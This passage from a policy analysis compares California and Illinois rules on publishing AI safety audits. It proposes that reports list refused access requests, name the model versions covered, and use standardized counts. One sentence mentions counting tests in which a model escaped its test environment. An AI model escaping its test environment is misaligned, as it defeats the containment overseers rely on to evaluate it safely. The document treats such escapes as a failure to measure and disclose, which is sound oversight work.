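| Which model versions the audit covered | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |
| When the findings stop being valid | Not required | Not required |

California requires auditors to state what they couldn't examine but doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Illinois requires publication, but the report doesn't have to list the requests a company refused. A rater needs a published report that lists refusals, because a report that finds no problems is weak evidence if the company withheld its incident records. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

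The missing model versions also matter because a rater shouldn't credit a new model with the results of an audit of its predecessor. The report could name each version examined and list the events that would end the audit's validity, such as a new release or a serious incident.

Raters could also compare companies more easily if auditors answered the same questions in the same format. For example, every report could state how many releases the auditor examined, how many of them followed the company's own rules, and how many tests ended with a model escaping its test environment. Illinois already requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable form and could extend this rule to audit findings. Companies could still keep the instructions for a dangerous test secret while publishing how many times they ran it and how many times their safeguards failed.
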